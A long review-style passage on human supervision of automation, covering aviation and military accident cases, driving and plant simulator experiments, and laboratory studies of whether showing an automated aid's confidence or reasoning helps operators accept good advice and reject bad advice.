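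An angle-of-attack alert would have pointed to the common cause, and the crew had about 11 minutes, far more than the operator in Tempe had. They were looking at the right displays and had full authority over the aircraft, but they did not know about MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the manuals and the training. An alert that the sensors disagreed would not have shown them that MCAS was moving the tail in response to one of those sensors. It would also have added another message to a cockpit that already had too many. Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* (2019) adds that none of the company's recommended pilot actions, checklists or training relied on the alert. Boeing was defending its decision, but this also means that a working alert would not have led the pilots to the right switches.

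The case for the alert is stronger for the previous night's flight, when the same aircraft flew to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor and MCAS repeatedly pushed its nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the tail motor. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to reach that solution, and MCAS activated 12 times before they did. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude messages but not the shaking column or the use of the cut-off switches. Mechanics worked from those symptoms and released the aircraft. The AOA DISAGREE message had not appeared, so the captain could not report it, but its procedure would have led the mechanics to the sensor. Unlike pilots fighting the controls, they would have had more than a few seconds to interpret the alert, and they could have replaced the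 sensor without knowing about MCAS.

The second crash is weaker evidence for the value of the alert. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The aircraft had no known faults before the flight. The NTSB concluded that the sensor lost its vane in flight, most likely in a bird strike, so there had been nothing for a mechanic to find. The board also noted that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators of the aircraft four months earlier. The Lion Air crew had neither the alert nor the information. The Ethiopian crew may have received the information but did not have the alert, so neither crash shows what pilots with both would have done.

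As in Tempe, the designers could have made the system act on its uncertainty. MCAS could have compared the sensors and stayed off when they disagreed, as it does in Boeing's redesign after the crashes. Pilots would still need to know that the function was off, but they would not have to work out why the nose kept dropping.

### The Patriot shootings

The operators of the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were watching their screens, unlike the operator in Tempe. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

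According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the Patriot battery's radar picked up an aircraft descending towards the battery, and the system's software classified the track as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but no reply came, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

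The inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq might have. The symbol was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The crew were looking in the right place, had the authority to hold fire, and had some time, so a message such as "fits this category, but also fits an aircraft coming in to land" might have persuaded them to wait.

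But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. Under the rule for when to judge for oneself, even advice with a substantial chance of being wrong may be worth following here, because taking time to judge could do nearly as much harm as an error. The crew also had only an indirect link to headquarters and no full picture of the aircraft around them, because their communications equipment was still in transit. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the software, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. A warning of uncertainty would have contradicted that training without giving them another way to identify the aircraft.

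The software might not have produced a warning at all. The track met all of its criteria, so a confidence score based on those criteria could have been high. To produce a useful warning, someone would first have had to test the criteria against the flight paths of friendly aircraft, and a developer who did that might have preferred to tighten them. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and called for more oversight by its operators. It also blamed failures in the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and in information sharing between units, which a better display at one battery would not have fixed.

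### Wider reviews and drivers' reports

These three cases were chosen because they are well known and may well be unusual, but reviews of many accidents suggest that confusion about automation is a recurring problem, at least in aviation. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a 2019 study by Gawron that found 26 accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing and working with it correctly. An earlier review by Funk and colleagues (1999) found that poor understanding of the automation and poor transparency of its behaviour were two of the biggest factors in automation-related accidents and incidents.

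We cannot judge from Gawron's count how dangerous the confusion was, because it leaves out the flights on which confused pilots landed safely and the accidents that automation prevented. Funk and colleagues' finding is more directly relevant, but a confidence score would not help a pilot who does not know which mode the autopilot is in.

Most car drivers have no professional training in supervising automation. The NTSB found inattention and over-reliance on driver assistance among the probable causes of two earlier Tesla crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Nordhoff and colleagues (2023) studied Tesla drivers who were still using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance. Of these, 46% believed that it improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency, 21% over-reliance, and 15% mind-wandering and driving while tired.

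The first two figures, 46% and 45%, add up to less than 100%, so they could come from different drivers and do not necessarily conflict, although Endsley, who reports these figures, thinks they do. For drivers who gave both answers, Endsley plausibly suggests that awareness becomes more variable. A driver who no longer has to steer can look around more and may notice more, but at other times pays less attention to the road. The 46% is weak evidence that Autopilot improved anyone's situation awareness, because it measures what drivers believe, and people judge their own situation awareness badly.

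If awareness varies in this way, a well-timed warning could help even a driver who is usually attentive. But the study did not compare drivers with and without such warnings, so it is stronger evidence that complacency is a problem than that any particular remedy would work.

### What accident reports leave out

Operators' own accounts do not always supply the missing information. The operator in Tempe told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not interacted with it and that nothing had needed her input. Without the recordings, it might have seemed that the display had distracted her from the road.

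Investigators with the same recordings can also disagree about causes. Ethiopia's final report on flight 302 blamed only Boeing, and both French and American authorities harshly criticised the report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). If experts cannot agree on how much the pilots' actions contributed, any estimate of what those pilots would have done with one more alert must be even less certain.

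A system may have been able to warn its operator before an accident, but this is only weak evidence that the warning would have prevented it. After a crash, investigators know which object mattered and can trace it back through the data. An operator on duty would see warnings about every object the system was unsure about at the time, and most of those objects would be harmless.

Successful interventions mostly go unrecorded, so accident reports make human supervision look worse than it is. The pilots who saved the Lion Air aircraft the night before it crashed filed a report so incomplete that the airline did not treat the flight as a serious incident. Their success became widely known only because of the crash. Other crews, with or without a working alert, may have dealt with bad sensor readings that nobody investigated.

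Companies could collect much better evidence from ordinary use. Whenever one of Uber's operators took over from the software, the tablet showed two icons, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd behaviour by the software. Uber could have matched those labels with the software's record of changing categories, and counted how often such changes preceded a necessary takeover and how often nothing happened. That would have shown whether an alert based on these changes was worth having before anyone had to rely on it.

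## Simulator experiments with pilots, drivers and plant operators

In a simulator, researchers can stage the same emergency for many operators and show the system's uncertainty to only some of them. This lets them measure the effect of showing it, which accident investigators can only estimate. In the main experiments, pilots and drivers who could see the uncertainty handled failures better. However, the display took some of the drivers' attention, and nuclear operators benefited from transparency in some kinds of automation but not others.

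### Ice on an aircraft

Ice on the wings or tail can make an aircraft stall, and the two stalls call for nearly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who mistakes one for the other can make things worse. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a simulator with a moving cockpit. Fifteen knew only how reliable the system was overall, and the other fifteen saw its continually updated confidence. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, describes the display as a line graph of the system's current and past confidence.

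The pilots who saw the graph had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This makes sense, because a pilot who can see that the system's confidence is low has much better reason to blame its advice when the aircraft fails to recover than a pilot who knows only that the system is usually right.

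The earlier rule for when operators should use their own judgment treated each decision as final. But a pilot can sometimes try one response, watch what happens and switch, so a low-confidence reading can be useful even to a pilot who accepts the advice. Rejecting all low-confidence advice, the worst policy in the worked example, would make the reading less useful.

This experiment is some of the best evidence for showing operators a system's confidence, because the participants were professionals and the researchers counted stalls instead of relying on pilots' opinions of the display. But it is only one experiment, with 15 people in each group. The graph's movement may also have kept pilots thinking about ice, whatever confidence level it showed.

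In a related experiment, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the situation, and nine had a command display that gave them instructions. Accurate information from either display improved pilots' handling of the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display or the icing condition was unfamiliar.

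A pilot with a status display has to work out what to do from the description, and may notice in the process that it doesn't fit what the aircraft is doing. An instruction lets the pilot skip that step. The experiment compared forms of advice, not confidence displays, but it suggests that a confidence figure would help most when attached to a description of the problem. A pilot who reads "60% sure that the ice is on the tail" has much more to check than one who reads "60% sure that you should pull the nose up".

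### Taking over from an automated car

Pilots scan their instruments as part of the job, but participants in the driving experiments had something else to do while their simulated cars drove themselves. The automation was then made to fail.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed some drivers a symbol, a stylised uncertain face among the dashboard instruments, when the situation was unclear for the automation. Each driver drove with both a more and a less reliable version of the automation. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision, the seconds left before impact if nothing changes. They also seemed to have better situation awareness and to know more about the automation's fallibility.

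Helldin and colleagues (2013) replaced the single symbol with seven bars, one for each level of uncertainty. Kunze reports that drivers who saw the bars spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things than drivers who did not, yet took over faster. The bars apparently let them save their attention for the moments when they might have to take over. This is a benefit if people are going to do other things anyway. However, drivers then rely on the display instead of the car, which makes a missing warning more dangerous.

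*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports the most detailed of these experiments. For 20 minutes, 34 participants searched for targets on a tablet while sitting in a mock-up of a Land Rover that drove itself along a simulated motorway at 70 mph. Fog reduced visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to 91. One group had a dashboard display of a number and a stylised heart that beat faster as the fog thickened, from 50 to 140 beats per minute. The screen turned red for half a second at each increase.

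Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car approached a stopped vehicle and alerted the driver to take over seven seconds before impact. Another car was passing on the right, so drivers could not safely swerve without looking.

| Average result | With the heartbeat | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
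| Time from the alert to the driver's first action | 2.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant, so drivers with the heartbeat had a larger margin and swerved less sharply but did not react measurably faster. This is probably because they already knew more about the traffic. The heart had been beating at its maximum rate for the last 40 seconds before the alert. During that time, these drivers spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in the previous 40 seconds, when visibility was good, and correspondingly less on the tablet, by about the same amount. They had also done better on a test of situation awareness midway through the drive, when the researchers froze the simulation, blanked the screens and asked about the surroundings.

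The 40 seconds matter because taking over involves more than taking hold of the controls. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take control. An alert seven seconds before impact does not give them that long, but an earlier sign of uncertainty might.

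Drivers without the heartbeat display did not significantly change where they looked as the fog thickened, although they could see it through the windscreen. Their reported trust in the car to drive safely did not vary with the fog either. Perhaps they didn't know that fog affects the car's sensors, or perhaps they were absorbed in the tablet. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. If drivers only lacked this knowledge about fog, a sentence in their training might have helped as much as the display.

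The researchers also calculated the displayed heart rate directly from the visibility, and the failure came when the heart was beating fastest. Real uncertainty estimates do not coincide with failures so neatly. No driver faced a failure while the heart was beating slowly, so the experiment did not test the case in which a confidence display could do harm.

The heartbeat and the face had different effects on trust. Beller and colleagues found that drivers with the face trusted the automation more. This may be because people value a machine that can detect its own limits, as the 2018 review of the SAT model proposed. But human-like features can also raise trust regardless of how well a machine works, and Kunze warns that this could interfere with calibration. Drivers with the heartbeat did not trust the car more than drivers without it, even when the heart was beating slowly. They trusted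 it less as the fog thickened, as calibrated drivers should. The contrast suggests that some of the extra trust in the earlier experiment may have come from the face's human-like appearance, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

### What a display costs in attention

The drivers with the heartbeat display had to keep checking it. Before the takeover alert, they spent 12% of their time looking at it instead of at the road or the tablet. They found fewer targets than the other group even when visibility was best. They reported more effort, though no more frustration, and particularly disliked having to watch the display for changes. Kunze reports that the graph in the icing experiment improved pilots' performance without taking too much of their attention, but professional pilots have much more practice than drivers at including an extra instrument in their scan.

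Moving the display closer to the driver's line of sight does not necessarily solve this. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) compared three designs for people watching a video on a head-up display, an image projected in front of the windscreen, while the car drives itself. One design showed the car's uncertainty, one interrupted the video, and one did both. Seeing Machines' 2026 summary of the same title reports that showing uncertainty alone may reduce attention to driving and lead people to misjudge the situation.

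Interruptions led people to alternate between the video and the road. Adding the uncertainty display to the interruptions seemed more promising, because people then paused the video voluntarily more often. Seeing Machines also reports that the design did not significantly affect how much of the video people remembered or how usable they found the system. The company sells driver-monitoring technology, so it has an interest in the subject, but an unfavourable result for the uncertainty display alone is easy to believe, because seeing low uncertainty next to a video gives people an excuse to keep watching.

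A display can also use a sense that the other task leaves free. Kunze developed one that drivers could notice without looking straight at it, and compared it with the heartbeat display in a simulator. Drivers glanced at the new display less and reported less effort, and the benefits for trust and driving remained.

Vibration works even when the driver is looking at a screen. Saghafian and colleagues cite a finding that touch can direct operators' attention more effectively than sound or sight. Preliminary tests of a vibrating car seat suggest that stronger pulses, or long pulses with short gaps, work well for signalling that uncertainty has passed a threshold. In the same tests, vibration worked poorly for signalling that uncertainty had fallen again, so drivers would need another sign that they could relax.

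*Feeling uncertain* describes a simulator test of a vibrating belt that conveyed where nearby vehicles were and how precisely the car's sensors had located them. In the test, both the driver's view and the car's sensors could be poor. Drivers performed better when the belt conveyed uncertain information than when it conveyed only information above a set confidence level, and they welcomed the uncertain signals when visibility was low. This counts against showing only alerts above a threshold, as the Copenhagen software did, at least for people who can combine an uncertain signal with what they see.

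Sound also reaches someone who is looking elsewhere, but a sound that tracked every small change in uncertainty would soon become tiresome. Sound is better suited to the few changes that call for action, with a visual display for the details.

The choice of visual display seems to matter less than one might expect. Kunze describes experiments with a stock-buying aid in which people did about equally well with blurred icons, numbers and phrases such as "tossup". They did better when the display distinguished more levels of uncertainty. Faces are poor at showing many levels because people have trouble telling similar expressions apart. When Kunze asked people to sort signals from low to high uncertainty, they ordered colours and animations most consistently.

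The placement of reliability information can also save attention. In a combat simulation by Neyedli and colleagues (2011), soldiers' equipment marked each figure as a friend or an unknown and showed the reliability of this marking either in the same symbol or in a separate one. People relied on the equipment more appropriately when one symbol showed both, presumably because they did not have to look in two places.

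All the driving displays so far, apart from the belt, combined different sources of uncertainty into one overall level. A driver who sees that level rise can't tell whether the problem is the lane markings or the vehicle ahead. People may also lose trust in everything a machine does because of one weak function. Keller and Rice (2010) had 36 people watch two gauges, each with an automated aid. One aid was always right, and the other was right 70%, 85% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. People with one imperfect aid monitored both gauges about equally well, as if they had merged the two aids into one. Kunze objects that placing the gauges side by side and giving the aids the same voice may have encouraged this. In a follow-up by Rice and Geels (2010), telling people how reliable each aid was made them more accurate.

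Showing a separate uncertainty level for each of the car's functions might therefore preserve drivers' trust in the functions that work well, but it gives them more to read. When Kunze tested this in a simulator, less experienced drivers benefited most, and the added workload limited the gains.

### Nuclear control rooms

A nuclear power plant has many small automatic devices. An interlock, for example, may prevent a pump from starting while a valve is closed. If operators can't see that the interlock is active, they may think the pump is broken.

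Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed operating crews in simulators that reproduce a whole plant. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed how interlocks, controllers, protective functions and other local automation were working. In the third, the automation carried out operating procedures itself, and separate displays of what it was doing did not produce these benefits.

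None of these displays showed how sure the automation was, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about uncertainty. They do suggest that making automation more visible does not always help. Skraaning and colleagues note that researchers are developing software to diagnose faults and automate procedures, partly to reduce operation and maintenance costs, which are the largest cost at many American nuclear plants. Such software is closer to the agent in the third experiment than to an interlock, so the experiments are also relevant to the automation that plants may adopt.

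The experiments differed in both the automation and the display, and either difference could explain the result. An operator can compare an interlock's status with the pump in front of them, but following an agent through a procedure means keeping track of its plan as well as the plant. The agent also had separate displays, which would have competed with the rest of the control room for the operator's attention. If placement was the problem, designers could solve it by showing the agent's actions on the displays that operators already watch, but that would not be enough if the problem was the automation.

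In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and found an overall trend in favour of transparency, though results varied by task, type of agent and how well designers had integrated the information into the main displays. Skraaning and colleagues focused on tests of the SAT model and reached a less favourable conclusion. Performance and trust improved in some tests but not in others, and the effects on situation awareness were small or absent. Designers also interpreted the model's levels differently across these tests, which makes it hard to say what the tests had in common.

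### Drone traffic and ships

Someone who supervises many machines at once has even less attention to give to each. Drones around airports may become too numerous for anyone to control by hand, so planners expect automation to route them while people supervise. In *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, Zou and Borst (2026) designed 20 pieces of information that such a system could show and surveyed air traffic controllers and drone experts about them. The respondents considered transparency essential, especially when the automation fails. In normal operation, they generally preferred information about the traffic and what the system was doing with it to information about how its algorithm worked.

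In an earlier project, software proposed solutions to conflicts between aircraft. It showed air traffic controllers the solution alone, a map of the routes the algorithm had considered, or a step-by-step preview with alternatives. According to Zou and Borst, the controllers preferred the solution alone because they were short of time. They thought the map and preview would be useful in training, and wanted them hidden during real operations but available on request.

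These are preferences, and people can be wrong about what helps them, but the worry about time has some experimental support. When researchers varied how much an autonomous system disclosed to the people supervising it in traffic, greater transparency improved situation awareness without adding to mental workload. It also offset the effect of heavy traffic on people's understanding of the system's reasoning. However, people took longer to grasp the system's decisions when the display included its reasons. A few extra seconds may be harmless on a ship that will not meet another vessel for ten minutes, but unacceptable to a controller with two aircraft converging.

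A confidence level is quicker to read than an explanation and could help a supervisor choose which of a hundred drones to look at. The survey could not test this because its participants were not controlling any traffic.

Operators who monitor ships from shore have the further difficulty that they cannot feel the ship move or look out from its bridge. Saghafian and colleagues summarise research in which experienced operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions and at managing emergencies with several alarms. The same warning may therefore be more useful to a former ship's officer than to a newcomer.

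### Rare failures, boredom and real stakes

Kunze and colleagues made the car fail only once because repeated failures would have been unrealistic, though they acknowledge that even one failure in 20 minutes is far too many to be realistic. The participants had also just practised emergency manoeuvres and been told that the automation could fail. Earlier research shows that people are less likely to detect a failure when failures are rarer, so both groups were probably more alert than ordinary drivers would be.

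It is hard to say which way this biases the comparison. Ordinary drivers without a display might be much less prepared than the control group, which would leave more room for a display to help. But ordinary drivers might also stop checking the display. In the experiment, the displayed heart reached its maximum rate in thick fog and a failure followed, whereas a commuter who drove through thick fog 20 times without incident would learn that a fast heartbeat did not mean trouble.

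In the longest of the driving simulator experiments, Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019) simulated a 30-minute commute on five consecutive days and let participants do whatever they liked while the car drove. One group had a display that showed the state of each sensor in green, amber or red. In an emergency on the fourth day, drivers with the display were quicker to look at the road and get at least one hand on the wheel. This is encouraging because they had already had three uneventful days in which to lose interest, though three days is very short compared with the months over which people get used to a car. In an earlier study, Large and colleagues found that people who monitored visual displays of uncertainty for long periods missed changes in them.

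Studies that follow people for longer may have to leave out emergencies. Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch videos of real driving every morning and evening for three days, with graphics that showed how sure the car was about vehicles, pedestrians and what the pedestrians would do next. A study like this can track changes in how safe people feel and how hard they have to concentrate, but it can't show whether they would catch a mistake, because they have no car to take over.

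Simulated crashes also hurt nobody, which could make participants careless. But participants know that researchers are recording where they look, which could equally make them more conscientious than they would be on the road. The operator in Tempe looked away from the road even though a camera was pointing at her and other people's lives were at stake.

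## Experiments on accepting or rejecting automated advice

A simulated car can fail only once or twice before the drive stops feeling realistic. Laboratory experimenters give up that realism to get more errors. A student uses a decision aid for a couple of hours, and the aid is wrong dozens of times, so the experimenters can measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. In most of these experiments, people decided better when they could see more of an aid's reasoning, but confidence labels made little or no difference. The result for labels is weaker evidence against confidence displays than it seems, because in the most thorough of the experiments even someone who used the labels perfectly would have gained very little.

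### Choosing a vehicle

Most of the experiments use a military task in which the participant decides which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have run one version for several years. Participants choose between two vehicles for each mission, which may travel by air, land or water. The better vehicle depends on how soon it would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would burn. The screen shows each factor's weight (45%, 45% and 10%, for example). A map shows conditions such as rain, which change a vehicle's figures if they lie on its route.

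A decision aid called the Recommender uses all this to propose one vehicle as Plan A. The participant accepts Plan A or picks the other vehicle, Plan B, and then finds out which was right. When the Recommender is wrong, it has left out a condition on the route or miscalculated its effect. The screen shows everything needed to catch the mistake, so a participant with enough time could work out the right choice without the Recommender.

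### Reasoning, projections and uncertainty

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) used an earlier version of the task, in which the aid suggested a best and a second-best plan. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays based on the levels of the SAT model. The aid was wrong on three of every eight missions. The simplest display gave the basic plan, the next added the aid's reasoning, and the fullest added projected outcomes and the uncertainty about them.

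Adding the reasoning raised correct use of the advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%, according to a passage the National Academies quote from the paper. Adding the projections and uncertainty raised them by a further 2% and 14%. Trust also rose, but workload and response times did not.

The last step had the effect a warning should have. People rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice, so they had not simply become more suspicious. If the increases are in percentage points, the last step added about six or seven correct decisions per 100. However, each participant saw only three wrong recommendations per display, so a 14-point improvement amounts to less than half an error avoided per person.

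The participants also had outside information that the aid did not take into account, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted, and this omission caused the aid's errors. A person who has that information and can see what the aid considered has a good chance of noticing what is missing.

A bigger problem for studying uncertainty is that the fullest display added projections and uncertainty information together. A forecast that a vehicle will arrive late can expose a bad plan without any statement of uncertainty. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) studied a similar base-defence task in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, and their group separated the two by adding uncertainty information to a display that already had projections. The National Academies report that this addition improved performance in the group's 2017 experiment.

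People did not necessarily like having the uncertainty information added. In Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, trust did not rise any further when the interface showed uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated an interface for managing uncrewed vehicles, found that performance improved but usability appeared to fall.

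These displays expressed doubt about particular inputs, with messages such as "it is uncertain how fog will affect UV speed". Operators can learn from such a message what to check, which they cannot learn from a statement that the aid is 60% sure of its recommendation. The evidence for these messages therefore does not necessarily apply to overall confidence figures.

### Sensitivity and bias

A new display can change people's decisions in two ways. It can change their sensitivity, which is how well they tell good advice from bad, or their response bias, which is how inclined they are to accept advice of either kind. Psychologists calculate both from the hit rate and the false alarm rate, which here is the share of wrong advice that people accept:

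d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero when people accept good and bad advice equally often, and bias, c, is negative when they lean towards accepting.

The invented operator who accepted 90% of an aid's good advice and 60% of its bad advice has a d′ of 1.03 and a c of −0.77. After a general warning lowers these rates to 80% and 40%, d′ is 1.09 and c is −0.29, so nearly all of the change is in bias.

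### Confidence labels on 200 missions

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested reasoning and confidence in the same experiment. Each of their 131 students completed 200 missions, had up to 25 seconds per mission, and could earn a bonus for doing well. The Recommender was right 75% of the time.

Every student did 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a full one. The sparse display showed only how much importance the Recommender gave each factor. The full display also showed which vehicle it rated better on each factor and charted its calculations. The chart included every condition the Recommender had taken into account and the projected effect. If the Recommender had overlooked some rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart.

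For 67 of the students, a label also described the Recommender as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that the labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, which matched how often the advice was right. In each block of 100 missions, it was right on 45 of the 50 marked "highly" and on 30 of the 50 marked "somewhat". The other 64 students saw no labels.

| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Right decisions |
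|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, no labels | 85% | 72% | 82% |
| Sparse, with labels | 87% | 72% | 83% |
| Full, no labels | 91% | 73% | 86.5% |
| Full, with labels | 91% | 73% | 86.5% |

The last column follows from the other two, given that three-quarters of the advice was right. (A summary table in the paper appears to swap the hit rates of the sparse and full displays, which contradicts both its text and its more detailed figures.)

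The full display raised average d′ from 1.81 to 2.15. Students also decided faster with it, found the work less demanding and trusted the Recommender more. The labels had no overall effect on any of these measures. Average d′ was 1.99 without them and 1.98 with them.

Students did respond to the labels. When the Recommender was labelled "highly" confident, they accepted 91% of its good advice and caught 64% of its errors. When it was labelled "somewhat" confident, they accepted 87% of the good advice and caught 74% of the errors. They also spent longer on the "somewhat" missions and found them harder work. The labels therefore changed bias but not sensitivity, and because each label appeared on half of the missions, the changes roughly cancelled out.

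Tatasciore and colleagues thought the two kinds of information might work better together, because a low-confidence label could prompt people to study the reasoning when it was most likely to contain a mistake. They found no sign of this. The full display helped about as much on "highly" confident missions as on "somewhat" confident ones.

### How much the labels could have helped

The aid in the worked calculation had the same two labels. The best simple policy, accepting the "90%" advice and judging the other cases alone, raised the operator's accuracy from 83% to 86.5%. In training, without the Recommender, the students were about as accurate as that operator working alone, getting 82% to 84% of missions right.

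With the sparse display they did no better than that, with or without labels. They may have done worse than they would have alone, because the training missions came first and people improve at this task with practice. With the full display they reached 86.5%, the same as the best policy in the calculation, but they did so by judging the advice better and did not need labels.

With the full display, students with labels would have gained nothing by accepting all the "highly" confident advice unread. They already got about 90% of those missions right, the same score that accepting all of it would have given them. With the sparse display, they got about 86% of those missions right, so accepting all of that advice would have added roughly two points to their total.

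A more skilful operator would keep checking everything but demand stronger evidence before rejecting "90%" advice than before rejecting "60%" advice. If advice has a chance p of being right, the bias that produces the most right decisions is

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′.

For someone with a d′ of 2, about the average here, the best bias is −0.20 for the "60%" advice and −1.10 for the "90%" advice. The students' biases were −0.23 and −0.53. Their bias was close to the best for the "60%" advice, but they were too reluctant to accept the "90%" advice.

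Students who used the labels perfectly would have made only about 1.5 more right decisions in 100 than students who used the same aid perfectly without them. The published spread of scores suggests a margin of error of two or three points on the difference between the groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain that small. These figures are rough because the formula assumes bell curves of equal width and the students varied a lot. The result is good evidence that labels like these don't help much when people can check every case themselves, but weak evidence about confidence displays in general.

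The calculation also implies that the students would have made the most correct decisions by catching fewer errors, rejecting only about 46% of the wrong "90%" advice instead of 64%. An organisation that keeps people in charge mainly to stop the machine's mistakes may not want this, even though more decisions would be correct overall.

### Steering a ship

There was more to gain in an experiment by Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. Students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with an aid called Caskade, which recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. Half of the 56 students also saw how confident Caskade was.

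| Caskade's stated confidence in a turn | Number of turns | Share that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 65–69% | 12 | 59% |
| 70–74% | 11 | 73% |
| 75–80% | 9 | 100% |

The figures separated good advice from bad fairly well. Treating each band as a single value gives an AUROC of about 0.74, slightly better than for the aid in the worked calculation. Yet students followed Caskade's turns about equally often with the figures (75.3%) and without them (72.2%), and their ships passed at similar distances. When Caskade was wrong, students with the figures followed it 60.6% of the time, against 51.3% for the others. The figures were meant to lower that rate, not raise it, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

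Across both groups, students rejected about a fifth of the advice in the top confidence band, although that advice was always correct. If they had accepted all of it, they would have followed correct advice on nearly two more of the 32 turns. Caskade was underconfident where it was most reliable. The confidence it displayed varied by only 15 percentage points across the three bands, while its actual accuracy varied by 41. The most useful information it could have shown students was that the top-band advice was always correct, but a student who reads "78%" has no reason to think so.

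The confidence figures may also have repeated what students could already see. Pharmer and colleagues gave Caskade lower confidence when the two possible turns were nearly equally safe, and these situations also looked difficult on the screen. Across both groups, students followed 81% of its advice on the easiest turns and 64% on the hardest. A confidence figure is most useful when a case looks easy to a person but is hard for the machine, or the reverse, and this experiment had few such cases.

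An explanation before the task seemed to work better. In a companion experiment, the researchers told 72 students that Caskade took account of the navigation rule favouring a right turn to pass behind another ship. When it correctly recommended a left turn, against the rule, students followed it 61% of the time, up from 48% in an earlier study. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%. However, the earlier version of Caskade had not taken account of the rule, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in the advice itself.

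### Why other experiments found a benefit

The pilots in the icing experiment did benefit from seeing the system's confidence. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time. Some pilots routinely rejected it, which was a good policy there, even though they also rejected some correct advice. Doing so is a bad policy when low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time. Much of the disagreement between the two experiments may therefore come from how accurate the low-confidence advice was.

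The experiments also differ in whether participants had a second task. In Wiczorek and Manzey's 2014 experiment, participants had one that the automation did not help with, and they did better with an alarm that had a middle level ("potentially too high") than with one that only distinguished "ok" from "too high". Bartlett and McCarley's participants only had to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. They did not use an aid's advice any better when the aid gave its certainty as a rating, a percentage or a ratio such as 39:1.

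This fits the rule for when to judge a case for oneself, since a signal that shows people where to look saves them little when checking takes almost no effort. The students choosing vehicles had only one mission to attend to. The drivers with the heartbeat display also had a tablet to look at, and they benefited from the display. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with a second task, which would be a much better test of whether confidence labels help people decide where to look.

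### Why people still miss the errors

The full display helped almost entirely by leading people to accept good advice they would otherwise have rejected. This is odd, because the display made the Recommender's mistakes visible. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pools six of the Western Australian group's experiments and shows the same pattern. More transparency raised the hit rate and d′, and made people faster and more inclined to agree with the Recommender, but it did not raise the correct rejection rate.

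Tatasciore and colleagues report that in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency lowered both the correct rejection rate and sensitivity. A detailed chart can make a recommendation look well founded to someone who does not check it against the map. A missing rain symbol is also easy to overlook, because nothing on the chart marks where it should be.

Mercado's participants rejected more bad advice with the fuller displays, most likely because they had information the aid lacked and could spot its mistakes by seeing what it had left out. In the Western Australian task, people find most errors only by redoing part of the calculation. Transparency may help people apply their own knowledge more than it helps them check a machine's calculations.

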